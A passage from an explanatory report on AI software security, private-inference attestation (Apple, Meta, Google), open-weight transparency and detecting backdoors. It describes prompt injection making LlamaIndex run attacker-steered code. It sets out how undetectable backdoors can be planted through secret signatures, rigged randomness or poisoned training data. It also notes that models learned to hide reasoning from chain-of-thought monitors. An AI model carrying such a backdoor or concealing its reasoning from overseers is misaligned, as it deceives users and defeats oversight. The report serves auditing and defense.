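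Shifat and colleagues collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned terms such as "llm", "openai" or "vllm", though 35 of them concerned packages that had little or nothing to do with language models. The team counted the labels GitHub had given each advisory from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software mistakes. The most frequent were code injection, with 24 cases, and command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each, all of which are familiar from ordinary software.

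The two studies disagree mostly about what to call things. Wang and colleagues count a flaw as specific to language models if it arises from features such as model files, prompt templates or generated text:

| Group | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets | 54 |
| Trusting text that the model generates | 24 |
| Workflows for operating models | 16 |
| Distributed training | 4 |
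| Total | 98 |

The first group includes 28 cases of unsafe deserialization while loading a model. This is the pickle problem again, and Shifat and colleagues would put it under a long-established CWE label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the third group comes from traditional attacks, but they count it as specific to language models because of what it affects. However, Shifat and colleagues were unlikely to discover a new class of weakness, because they counted labels from an existing list.

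The 24 cases of misplaced trust in generated text are arguably the newest kind of flaw. In one, the LlamaIndex library ran Python code written by a language model without checking it or isolating it from the rest of the system. An attacker who could influence the prompt could get the model to write harmful code, and the library would run it. Any competent auditor would be suspicious of a line that runs unchecked code, but this flaw is unusual because the attacker's input reaches that line through a model whose output nobody can fully predict from the source code.

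Shifat and colleagues found something similar when they went beyond the CWE labels and sorted 100 of the advisories by a list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Of these, 44 involved supply-chain risks, 20 involved giving the model too much power to act, and 18 involved prompt injection (input that manipulates the model). More than a third involved several risks.

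Auditors can still use most of their old methods on the code, but their threat model has to change. It should treat anything the language model writes as possibly coming from an attacker.

### Using a language model to search for variants

Text-comparison tools can find copied files, but they struggle once programmers have reworked the code, and they can't help when two teams have made the same mistake independently. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents INFRASCOPE, a tool that looks for "variants", which are flaws that have the same trigger as a known one, even if the code looks quite different.

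The researchers first checked whether variants were common enough to justify searching for them. They collected 688 repositories of AI infrastructure software and 251 published vulnerabilities from 18 projects, and found the same problems recurring in similar functions. For example, unsafe deserialization while loading models accounted for nine vulnerabilities in five projects.

Two similar flaws show why the search is difficult. LLaMA-Factory, a program for fine-tuning models, let users specify the location of an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and then loaded that file unsafely. Another fine-tuning program, ms-swift, has a similar web interface and the same unsafe loading step, but its interface builds a command and launches a separate process to load the file. A tool that follows function calls from the user's input to the loading step would be unable to continue past that launch.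 INFRASCOPE found the ms-swift flaw by starting from the one in LLaMA-Factory.

INFRASCOPE works in three stages. In the first, a language model reads about the known vulnerability and the code that contains it, then writes a structured description: where the attacker's input enters, how it travels, which dangerous operation it reaches, what check is missing, and what an attacker would need. The model also maps each repository that might contain a variant. It assigns files to modules by role, such as "checkpoint formats" or "serving API", using a fixed list of roles that people wrote. CodeQL works out which modules call which. INFRASCOPE then scores the repositories by similarity to the original and keeps the closest.

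In the second stage, the model searches the selected repositories. It starts with modules that do the same job as the flawed ones, then checks modules that call them or that they call, and finally the rest. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the tool keeps a separate record of which files the model has inspected and which suspected flaws it has ruled out. In the main test, each search ran for at most three rounds.

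In the last stage, a coding agent checks each candidate against the code to catch false alarms. It classifies each one as exploitable, exploitable only under certain conditions, not exploitable, or a risky library that the program does not expose to attack. When it is safe, the agent also writes a small test attack and runs it in an isolated container.

### What the search found

Dong and colleagues compared INFRASCOPE with two other tools, using eight known vulnerabilities and 20 repositories. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they gave a description of the known flaw and told to find similar ones. The other was Vulnhalla, which runs CodeQL and has a language model filter the results. The researchers judged by hand which candidate flaws were real.

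| | INFRASCOPE | Claude Code | Vulnhalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates reported | 31 | 64 | 26 |
| Real | 24 | 25 | 10 |
| False alarms | 7 | 39 | 16 |
| Real flaws missed | 45 | 44 | 59 |
| Share of reports that were real | 77% | 39% | 38% |
| Tokens used, in millions | 52 | 384 | 15 |

INFRASCOPE found almost as many real flaws as Claude Code did, while raising less than a fifth as many false alarms and using about a seventh as many tokens. Mapping all 20 repositories cost about 63 cents in computing at the model supplier's prices.

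But all three tools missed most of the flaws. INFRASCOPE found 24 of the 69 that the researchers had identified, or 35%. The true share is probably lower, because the 69 came from candidates that the tools had turned up, and nobody knows how many flaws the 20 repositories contain. Many of the missed flaws were in a voice-cloning program, GPT-SoVITS, whose web interface has many parallel routes to the same kind of mistake. INFRASCOPE ran out of rounds before it reached the relevant files. When given more rounds, it reported these flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost.

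The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, throughout their evaluation, so the comparison with Claude Code is presumably weak evidence of how Claude Code would perform with one of Anthropic's own models. They expect INFRASCOPE to improve with better models too, and cite Anthropic's Mythos as a sign that automated bug-hunting across whole codebases is becoming practical.

In a separate trial, INFRASCOPE searched a single project, OpenClaw, for variants of a flaw in the list of commands that OpenClaw may run without asking. The flaw arose because the check read a command differently from the computer's command interpreter. INFRASCOPE found a second way around the same list and a related gap in the checks on who may use a Discord voice channel. It then started searching irrelevant modules because its list of roles did not suit a program like OpenClaw. After the researchers corrected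 the mistake by hand, the tool found a third flaw, in the Android app.

### What remains for people to do

More testing would not have removed INFRASCOPE's seven false alarms. In several cases the test attack did run the suspicious code, but running it was the program's purpose. One false alarm came from a notebook tool in NVIDIA's IsaacSim that executes whatever code its user types. This would be a serious flaw if strangers could reach the tool, but normally only an authorised user can. Other false alarms involved files that only the system's operator could supply.

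Settling such cases requires knowing who should be allowed to do what, which the source code often doesn't specify. The safetensors auditors had the same trouble grading the flaw in the conversion script. A language model could guess better if projects wrote down their security assumptions, but a person would still have to decide what those assumptions should be.

Maintainers also have the final say on whether a report is valid. Dong and colleagues claim that INFRASCOPE found over 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities across the main test and the OpenClaw trial. When the paper came out, maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVE numbers. The others may have been waiting for an answer, but until maintainers respond, the count of real flaws rests partly on the researchers' own judgement.

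Maintainers spend time on every report, whether or not it is valid. They have to read it, try to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters and, if it does, write and test a repair. If the projects in the experiment had received all of Claude Code's reports unfiltered, their maintainers would have investigated 39 false alarms to get 25 real flaws. With INFRASCOPE's reports, they would have investigated seven false alarms to get 24 real flaws. Volunteers, such as most of OpenClaw's maintainers, could stop reading machine-generated reports altogether if too many are false alarms. It seems fair to expect whoever runs the tool to check the reports first, since they chose to generate them.

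Developers were already posting more and more security questions about these projects. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to models there, and trained a classifier to find those about security. It selected 312,868, a rough count because they tested the classifier on only 100 posts. They found that security posts were growing far faster than the number of formal CVE entries. In a sample of 753 that they read closely, unsafe deserialization was among the most common problems developers raised.

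Cheap searches could therefore do much to make up for the narrow scope of one-project audits. After an audit finds a flaw, someone could check dozens of related projects for it for a few dollars, work that no client would pay a consulting firm to do. But finding and publicly reporting a flaw doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. Both SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had flaws that were already public. SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis but still had only a partial fix, and Sarathi-Serve, a research project, had none.

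## Checking that the reviewed code is the code that runs

Audits and bug searches examine published code, but someone who sends a private message to an AI service also needs to know that the server runs that code. Normally they have only the company's word for it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes its cloud AI service of the same name, points out that this problem remains even if a service uses only open-source software, because users' devices have had no widely deployed way to tell whether the operator has modified it.

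Apple introduced its service in 2024 and set out to let outsiders check it. Meta built Private Processing, which can summarise WhatsApp messages, and Google built Private AI Compute. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) presents Google's service as a way to use Gemini models in the cloud with the privacy of on-device processing. All three companies say that even they cannot read what the user sends, and they support this claim with roughly the same chain of evidence, from the published software to a check on the user's phone.

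### One request through Apple's service

If an iPhone user asks for help with a long document and the job is too large for the phone, Apple has to do several things before the phone will send the document anywhere.

Apple publishes the binaries, the machine code its servers execute, for every production release of Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, it releases source code only for certain key components, under a limited-use licence. Reading a binary is slow and specialised work, so most users have to trust that enough capable people have done it. Those people don't need to trust Apple's compiler, because they examine the program in the form that runs.

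A build turns source code into the binary that runs. If all the source code were available and the build were reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same binary, anyone could rebuild the software and compare the result with Apple's. Even a date that the compiler writes into the file can make otherwise identical binaries differ. Apple has released only part of its source code, so this check is not possible for the whole system. A researcher who reads the source of one component must therefore trust that Apple built the running version from it, or analyze the binary.

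Apple next computes a cryptographic fingerprint, which it calls a measurement, of the software. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, for instance one with 256 binary digits. Changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different number, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. Relying on the mathematics requires little trust, but it is more important to know which files Apple included, because the fingerprint does not detect changes to any it left out.

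Apple records the fingerprints in a transparency log, a public list that it can add to but cannot change or shorten without detection. Such logs typically keep a running hash that depends on every earlier entry, so anyone who saved an old copy can detect a later alteration. This works only if outsiders save copies and compare them, and Apple supplies a tool for checking the log. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing the binary. A phone may therefore trust software that no outsider has examined yet, though Apple can't substitute a cleaner version afterwards.

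The phone can now ask a server to identify itself. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a distant machine is running. On Apple's own servers it depends on the Secure Enclave, a security processor that iPhones also contain. The server sends the phone its signed fingerprints and a public key for encryption, and the phone applies a rule:

send only if the hardware certificate is valid and the attested fingerprints match a release in the public log

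The phone sends data only to a server that passes the check. It encrypts the request so that only a server holding the matching private key can read it, and the Secure Enclave keeps that key from being copied. The user must still trust the phone to apply this rule, and Apple wrote the phone's software too. Apple has published the source code of the component that makes the check, so researchers can at least see how it should work.

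Users have to trust Apple most on the hardware. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and signs the software. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. These precautions make it hard for a thief or a dishonest employee to slip in a modified server, but they offer less protection against Apple itself. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that attestation would give users only limited guarantees, since Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

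Apple also tries to stop an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. Each request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the user, and travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay operators and points out that they could defeat this protection by colluding with Apple.

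Finally, the server answers the request and then deletes it. The server has no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a machine and inspect it, and it can export only logs and metrics specified in advance.

In June 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel CPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation there relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. This partly answers Trail of Bits' objection, because a forger would have to defeat both vendors' protections. However, Apple still approves all the software, and it said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

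### Where Meta and Google depart from the design

Two outside reviews describe the other services in enough detail to compare them with Apple's. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) discusses the firm's pre-launch audit of Meta's system. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the administrator's software. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the security firm NCC Group's review of Google's system.

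| Part of the chain | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's chips; from 2026 also NVIDIA, Intel and Google chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs |
| What outsiders can examine | All production binaries and some source code | Server images that were hard to reproduce at the time of the audit | In 2025, fingerprints and an open-source encryption library; the rest only with Google's permission |
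| Public log | Fingerprints of all code on the servers | A software record that relied on one central party being honest | Fingerprints of the server binaries |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's phone | The user's phone | In 2025, Google's servers; Google's 2026 design adds a check by the user's device |
| Hiding the user's address | Outside relay | Relay using the same protocol as Apple's | Outside relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly |

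The largest difference is the check on the phone. In Google's 2025 design, the phone encrypted its request with a public key built into its software. Google's Keystore system held the matching private key and would use it only for a server with a valid token. Borg Prime, which controls the tasks running on Google's network, issued the tokens and was supposed to do so only after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relied on Google's systems to do the check.

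Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that Google as a whole organisation could make Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a modified server that copied users' data. They consider this unavoidable because the TPUs have to work on unencrypted data and Google makes them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they can handle only simple tasks, and a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks do.

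The maker of the hardware does have this power, but some ways of abusing it are much easier than others. Hiding an extra data channel in a chip would take a long time and involve many engineers, while issuing a fraudulent token requires only a change to software that outsiders can't see. A phone that checks the server for itself prevents the use of fraudulent tokens, but not of a hidden channel.

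### What the auditors found

| | Meta (Trail of Bits) | Google (NCC Group) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 12 weeks | 100 person-days |
| High-severity findings | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 4 |
| Informational | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 11 |
| Repairs | 16 complete, 4 partial, 8 left alone | In progress; no repair count published |

The figures for Meta come from Trail of Bits' catalogue entry for the audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), and from the firm's later account of the repairs. Several of the serious findings were flaws that could defeat the purpose of an attestation while leaving it valid.

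In one case, Meta's servers loaded a configuration file after taking the fingerprint. The file contained environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One such setting can make a program load extra code, and a dishonest employee could have used it to add code that copied every message. The fingerprint would still have matched because it didn't cover the file. Meta now allows only safe characters in these settings and rejects dangerous settings by name.

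The fingerprint also omitted the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. An attacker in control of the host machine could have gained access to protected memory by adding a fake device to these tables. Meta wrote a new bootloader, the program that starts the system, to verify them.

Another flaw was that Meta's attestations contained nothing that tied them to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into one server and stole its keys could have saved the attestation and presented it to WhatsApp users indefinitely from a fake server anywhere in the world. Meta fixed this by putting a random number from the user's device into each attestation, so an old one no longer works.

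The auditors also found that the system did not check the attestations of the NVIDIA processors that ran the language models. They rated the lack of reproducible server images as high severity, because outside researchers need to rebuild and examine those images to verify the system. Trail of Bits says Meta has made progress on this but that full reproducibility remains difficult. That is a substantial gap for a service whose selling point is outside verification. The eight issues that Meta chose not to fix were all of low or informational severity, and the full report gives Meta's reasons.

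Meta's servers also stored and loaded models as pickle files, a format that can run code when loaded. The auditors rated this as informational, presumably because an attacker would first have to replace a file inside Meta's systems.

### The limits of NCC Group's review

NCC Group's ten consultants worked on Google's service between April and September 2025. They spent 85 days on technical review (21 on the architecture, 20 on encryption and attestation, and 44 on selected components) and 15 on preparing the public report. Trail of Bits' 12 weeks are probably person-weeks, as in the safetensors audit, or about 60 working days. So NCC Group probably spent longer, and it found fewer problems, none of them high-severity.

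This does not show that Google's system was safer. The two firms grade findings differently, and NCC Group's review excluded the phone apps, the implementation of one of the two encryption protocols that connect the parts of Google's service, and the AMD-based platform that isolates the servers. Several of the worst flaws in Meta's system were in how it used the equivalent AMD platform.

The review was thin in places even within its scope. The consultants lacked permission to use Google's internal tools, so they checked that crashing programs did not save users' data by watching Google staff demonstrate this over a shared screen. They quickly reviewed more than 370 services that the system was allowed to contact, and sometimes guessed which code definition was the right one. Elsewhere in their report, they nevertheless say that they fully covered every component in this part of the work.

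The most serious privacy finding, which the consultants rated medium, was that someone with access to several of Google's servers might identify a user by timing. If only one person connects just before a request arrives, the request is probably theirs. Google replied that this matching is difficult because many people use the service at once. The consultants agreed that this helps but still considered timing the most prominent privacy risk, partly because a lone insider could attempt it with little chance of detection.

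The consultants also found weaknesses in the checking tools. Google's instructions for fingerprinting a set of signing keys joined several names with spaces before hashing them. A configuration called "alice bob" with a key called "charlie" would therefore produce the same text, and so the same fingerprint, as a configuration called "alice" with a key called "bob charlie". The practical effect appeared minimal. A function in the encryption library reported success when there were no successful attestations to check. The consultants called this fragile but had no attack that exploited it.

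An auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to carry out the verification procedure, so only Google and the people it gave access to could tell whether someone had compromised the service. The public could see the software's fingerprints but could not examine the software itself.

Google has since changed the design of Private AI Compute, which previously erased everything after each task. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that works across a user's devices. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) explains that the memory will stay encrypted on Google's servers, with the keys on the user's devices, and that a protected server will decrypt it briefly when the model needs it. Google also published a tamper-proof record of its server software, and devices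 will be able to verify that software before they send personal data.

These changes address the main weaknesses in the 2025 design, but the memory means that a compromised server could now expose any stored history it decrypts, as well as the current request. Trail of Bits lists a "Secure Server-Side Memory Audit" of the service, dated September 2026, and Google says it has published the results of an independent audit, presumably the same one. The listing gives no scope, staff time, findings or repairs, so it doesn't show whether the auditors examined the AMD platform and phone apps that NCC Group had left out.

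### A flaw in genuine software

Apple gave outside auditors early access to its service and then opened its research tools to everyone. Anyone with a suitable Mac can run a slightly modified copy of the server software, inspect it and try to break it. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a flaw that one of the company's researchers had found in this way. The program that sets up Apple's servers could write files where it should not, and the researcher used it to redirect a test server's operating data to a machine he controlled. One of the checks that might have prevented this was an empty function in the published source code. Apple paid $150,000 for the report.

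The case is good evidence that public access helps, since an outsider found a serious problem without being hired or approved by Apple. It also shows that genuine software can be insecure. The faulty program was Apple's own, so a phone comparing the program's fingerprint with the log would have found a match.

### What a valid attestation proves

If the hardware is sound and the fingerprint covers everything that matters, a valid attestation proves which programs handled the user's data. Someone still has to read those programs to learn what they do with the data.

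The fingerprint can cover the model too. Apple protects the integrity of its model files in the same way as its code. An outside evaluator could record the fingerprint of the weights it tested and later confirm that the public service was using the same ones. The company would not have to reveal the weights, because nobody can work them out from the fingerprint.

Dangerous weights can still have a valid fingerprint. The customer-service model with the secret refund phrase would pass every check. The fingerprint contains no information about the training data or the code that produced the weights. Attestation also doesn't guarantee that the software works correctly. If Anthropic's servers had been attested in 2025, the compiler bug that affected Claude's answers could have been part of the approved software.

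### Could a frontier developer's main service use it?

The size of the service is no longer a convincing objection. Google said in a November 2025 technical brief that the infrastructure behind Private AI Compute can serve its most advanced models at millions of queries per second. Apple's move to Google's data centres shows that a company can also build such a system with NVIDIA processors, without relying entirely on its own chips.

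Developers have their own reason to want this technology, because the same attestation can protect both the customer's data from the developer and the developer's weights from whoever owns the data centre. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a system that releases the key to a model's weights only after the server has proved which software it is running.

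Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports that the Canadian developer Cohere plans to make the full software behind its protected service open source, so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says OpenAI and Anthropic had both published white papers on private inference before OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing it. Moving all of ChatGPT to such a system would be a much larger step than this test.

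The main technical difficulty is the amount of software reviewers would have to examine. A frontier service may include a search tool, file storage, memory, several models and connections to other companies' programs. It may run on several kinds of chip, as Claude does, each with its own software and form of attestation. The developer changes much of this constantly. A log would record every change, but reviewers would struggle to keep up, and one overlooked configuration file could undo the guarantee, as it did in Meta's system. NVIDIA also warns that its protected containers do not cover application flaws, or the network and storage outside the protected hardware.

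A developer could attest to software that stores suspicious requests for review, and users could read the published code to see when it does so. Google's service already runs a safety filter on the model's answers inside the protected system. Developers might still object that they need to see requests to catch misuse, but this objection applies more to Apple's privacy rules, which forbid keeping the data, than to attestation.

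Some early evidence also suggests that a provider's protected-hardware label is not enough to trust on its own. Miller describes an experiment in which HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which offers only inference in protected hardware. Three providers are a very small sample, and a secret can leak before it reaches the protected machine. Still, attestation does little for a customer who does not check it or does not know what the attested program does.

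### A training cluster

Attestation would be even more useful in training, because outsiders can't afford to repeat a frontier run. In principle, protected hardware could sign a record of the run:

fingerprints of the training code, the data and the starting weights → fingerprint of the final weights

An auditor who had read the code and examined the data could then confirm that the developer had used them to produce the model. Hardware for this is beginning to appear. IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) reports that AMD and Google call Google's TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced protection of this kind, and that it supports fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as inference. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before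 giving it access to protected memory, and Google claims that the performance penalty is near zero.

That still falls short of verifying how a company trained a frontier model. Google is marketing the system to businesses and governments that want to adapt models with private data, and TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. The largest training runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips fail, and engineers restart the run, change settings and sometimes alter the data. The signed record would have to include every change, and a single unprotected machine could feed false results into the calculation.

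Even with a complete record, the auditor would have to examine a huge dataset, because a fingerprint of the data does not reveal a few hundred poisoned transcripts inside it. The record would also cover only the training done on the protected machines. The developer could train the finished weights further on an ordinary cluster, and outsiders would notice only if the public service also had to attest to its weights and the two fingerprints did not match.

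## Open weights with closed training code: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Attestation lets a customer confirm which weights a service is running without seeing them. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machine without having to trust a server. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the code or data used to train them.

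### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the models. The larger model has 117 billion weights, and OpenAI compressed most of them to just over four bits each so that it fits on one high-end graphics processor. The company also published the tokenizer, the code that arranges a conversation in the format the models expect, sample code for running them, and example tools.

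OpenAI withheld gpt-oss's training code, training data and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that OpenAI was keeping its "crown jewels" to itself, including the data and methods behind its most advanced models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail but has only a few sentences on the training data. The data was "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI removed some hazardous material, especially on biology, using filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Later stages used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, with techniques similar to those used for OpenAI's o3.

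OpenAI accurately calls the models "open-weight", but the name gpt-oss is confusing because "OSS" usually stands for open-source software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Among other things, it requires developers to list all the training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and to say where to get it. OpenAI published no such lists for gpt-oss, so the models do not meet that definition.

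### A fully open model for comparison

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes much more about its Olmo models. In November 2025, Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced the release of the "entire model flow", and the institute updated the models to version 3.1 in December. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the Olmo team, says the models come with full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. VentureBeat reports that they have the same Apache 2.0 licence as gpt-oss.

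| Artefact | gpt-oss | Olmo 3 | What an outsider can find out with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Released | Released | How the model responds to a given input, and how easily further training changes it |
| Code for running the model | Released | Released | Whether the software around the model has security flaws |
| Training data | Short description | Released | Whether a particular text, test question or planted example was in the data |
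| Training code | Withheld | Released | What the training rewarded, and how the developer carried it out |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Withheld | Released | At what stage a behaviour appeared |
| Training logs | Total processor time only | Released | Whether the run had crashes, restarts or changes of settings |
| Tests | Results released, some questions private | Results and evaluation tools released | Whether the published scores are right |

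Some of OpenAI's claims about gpt-oss are easy to check with the weights alone. For example, the model card gives June 2024 as the models' knowledge cutoff, which anyone can test by asking them about later events.

OpenAI also makes claims about the training itself, including that it put no direct optimization pressure on the models' chain-of-thought reasoning. This matters to anyone who monitors that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had found that models can learn to hide their thinking when training penalises "bad thoughts". To confirm the claim, a reviewer would need to see the code that calculated the rewards and evidence that OpenAI trained the models with it. A tester can measure how much gpt-oss knows about dangerous biology, but would need the training data to find out what OpenAI's filter missed.

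Olmo's openness has practical limits too. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* puts Olmo 3's main dataset at six trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read, so an auditor has to search for something in particular. The auditor also needs evidence that the published code and data produced the published weights. In principle, an auditor could get some by starting from one of the intermediate checkpoints, running the code on the next portion of the data, and seeing whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. This would take a small fraction of the compute needed for a full run, although tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic would probably prevent an exact match.

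Repeating a whole run is more realistic with small models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, again with training code and intermediate checkpoints. Fully open models can also be large. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM released K2 Horizon, a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, about three times the size of gpt-oss-120b. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the release includes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

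### OpenAI's score for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. The researchers had changed many of the indicators, so some of the fall may be due to the new ones being harder to meet. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share.

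The index assessed OpenAI on o3, a closed model, rather than on gpt-oss. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which lists the individual scores, gives OpenAI one of those 34 points, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI got no points for the size of the training data, the stages of training or access to training code.

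OpenAI also scored zero on whether any independent third party had direct access to the training data. A company can earn that point without publishing the data by giving an auditor confidential access and naming the auditor.

gpt-oss would have done better on the indicators for the model itself, since OpenAI published its weights, size and architecture. It would probably have gained little on data and code. The index requires the size of the data to at least one significant figure, and "trillions of tokens" is vaguer than that. It also asks for code that lets others both train and run the model, and OpenAI supplied only the code for running it.

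Other open-weight developers vary widely in how open they are. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are more influential, averaged 30. Publishing weights is therefore a weak predictor of how open a company will be with the rest.

### Looking for a hidden behaviour in the weights

Suppose someone published the weights of the customer-service model that grants a refund whenever it sees a secret phrase. An auditor could question the model without limit on a private machine, but would still have to find the phrase. gpt-oss has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so the number of possible five-token phrases is:

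201,088⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁶

Testing all the phrases at a billion a second would take about ten billion years. The trigger could also be longer, or be a style of writing instead of a fixed phrase.

An auditor who has the weights can search for a backdoor's trigger systematically instead of guessing. One method calculates how small changes to the input would alter the output, then follows the changes that move it towards a suspicious answer. Others look for unusual patterns in the network's internal values. The search for a trigger, called "trigger inversion", sometimes works, but finding nothing does not rule out a backdoor.

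Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better searching cannot always solve this problem. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get whatever decision it wants on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last few digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

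The researchers proved this for different kinds of model, with different assumptions:

| Models covered | What the auditor can have | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Models using random Fourier features | Weights, training data and the random numbers used in training | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve |
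| Networks with one hidden layer of simple units called ReLUs | Weights, training data and the random numbers used in training | It is hard to find a small, tightly connected group planted in a large random network |

Cryptographers generally believe these assumptions but have not proved them.

The method that works for any classifier uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The dishonest company adds a component to the model that changes the decision if the loan application contains a hidden valid signature. The bank would almost never produce a valid signature by accident, so it could test applications for years without triggering the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to make the backdoor survive further training. However, an auditor with the weights might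 notice the extra component, so we can conclude little about open-weight models from this proof.

Random Fourier features are a greater worry for auditors. Such a model passes its input through many randomly chosen wave functions and learns only how to combine the results. The dishonest company uses the correct algorithm and the correct data but draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution that looks random to anyone without the key. An auditor could read all the code and inspect the data, the weights and the random numbers themselves without finding anything wrong.

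Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. A signed record of a training run would therefore need to cover the source of its random numbers as well as its code and data.

These white-box proofs do not cover gpt-oss-120b, a 36-layer transformer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to neural networks that the developer has scrambled. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of scrambling, is possible. The paper also uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking content, to adapt the idea to language models. Developers do not normally scramble their models, so an auditor could reasonably treat scrambled weights as suspicious.

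### Recovering a backdoor from examples

More recently, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some good news about backdoors that enter a model through poisoned training examples, as in the refund case. The attacker uses labelled examples to teach the model a rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

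Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When learning the secret meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance. Backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics also became recoverable as they became effective.

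The result is less useful for auditing gpt-oss, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has no such examples. Kaneko states that reconstructing a backdoor is a separate problem from detecting one.

The proof also assumes that the training procedure is public apart from the secret rule, but OpenAI has not published its procedure. A defender could train the same architecture in another way, but might need more examples than the attacker did. The proof covers only backdoors that enter through the labels on training examples, so its limit would not apply to a dishonest employee who could edit the weights directly or rig the random numbers.

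There is no particular reason to suspect that gpt-oss has a backdoor, but ruling one out would require both the weights and evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

### METR's review of the fine-tuning tests

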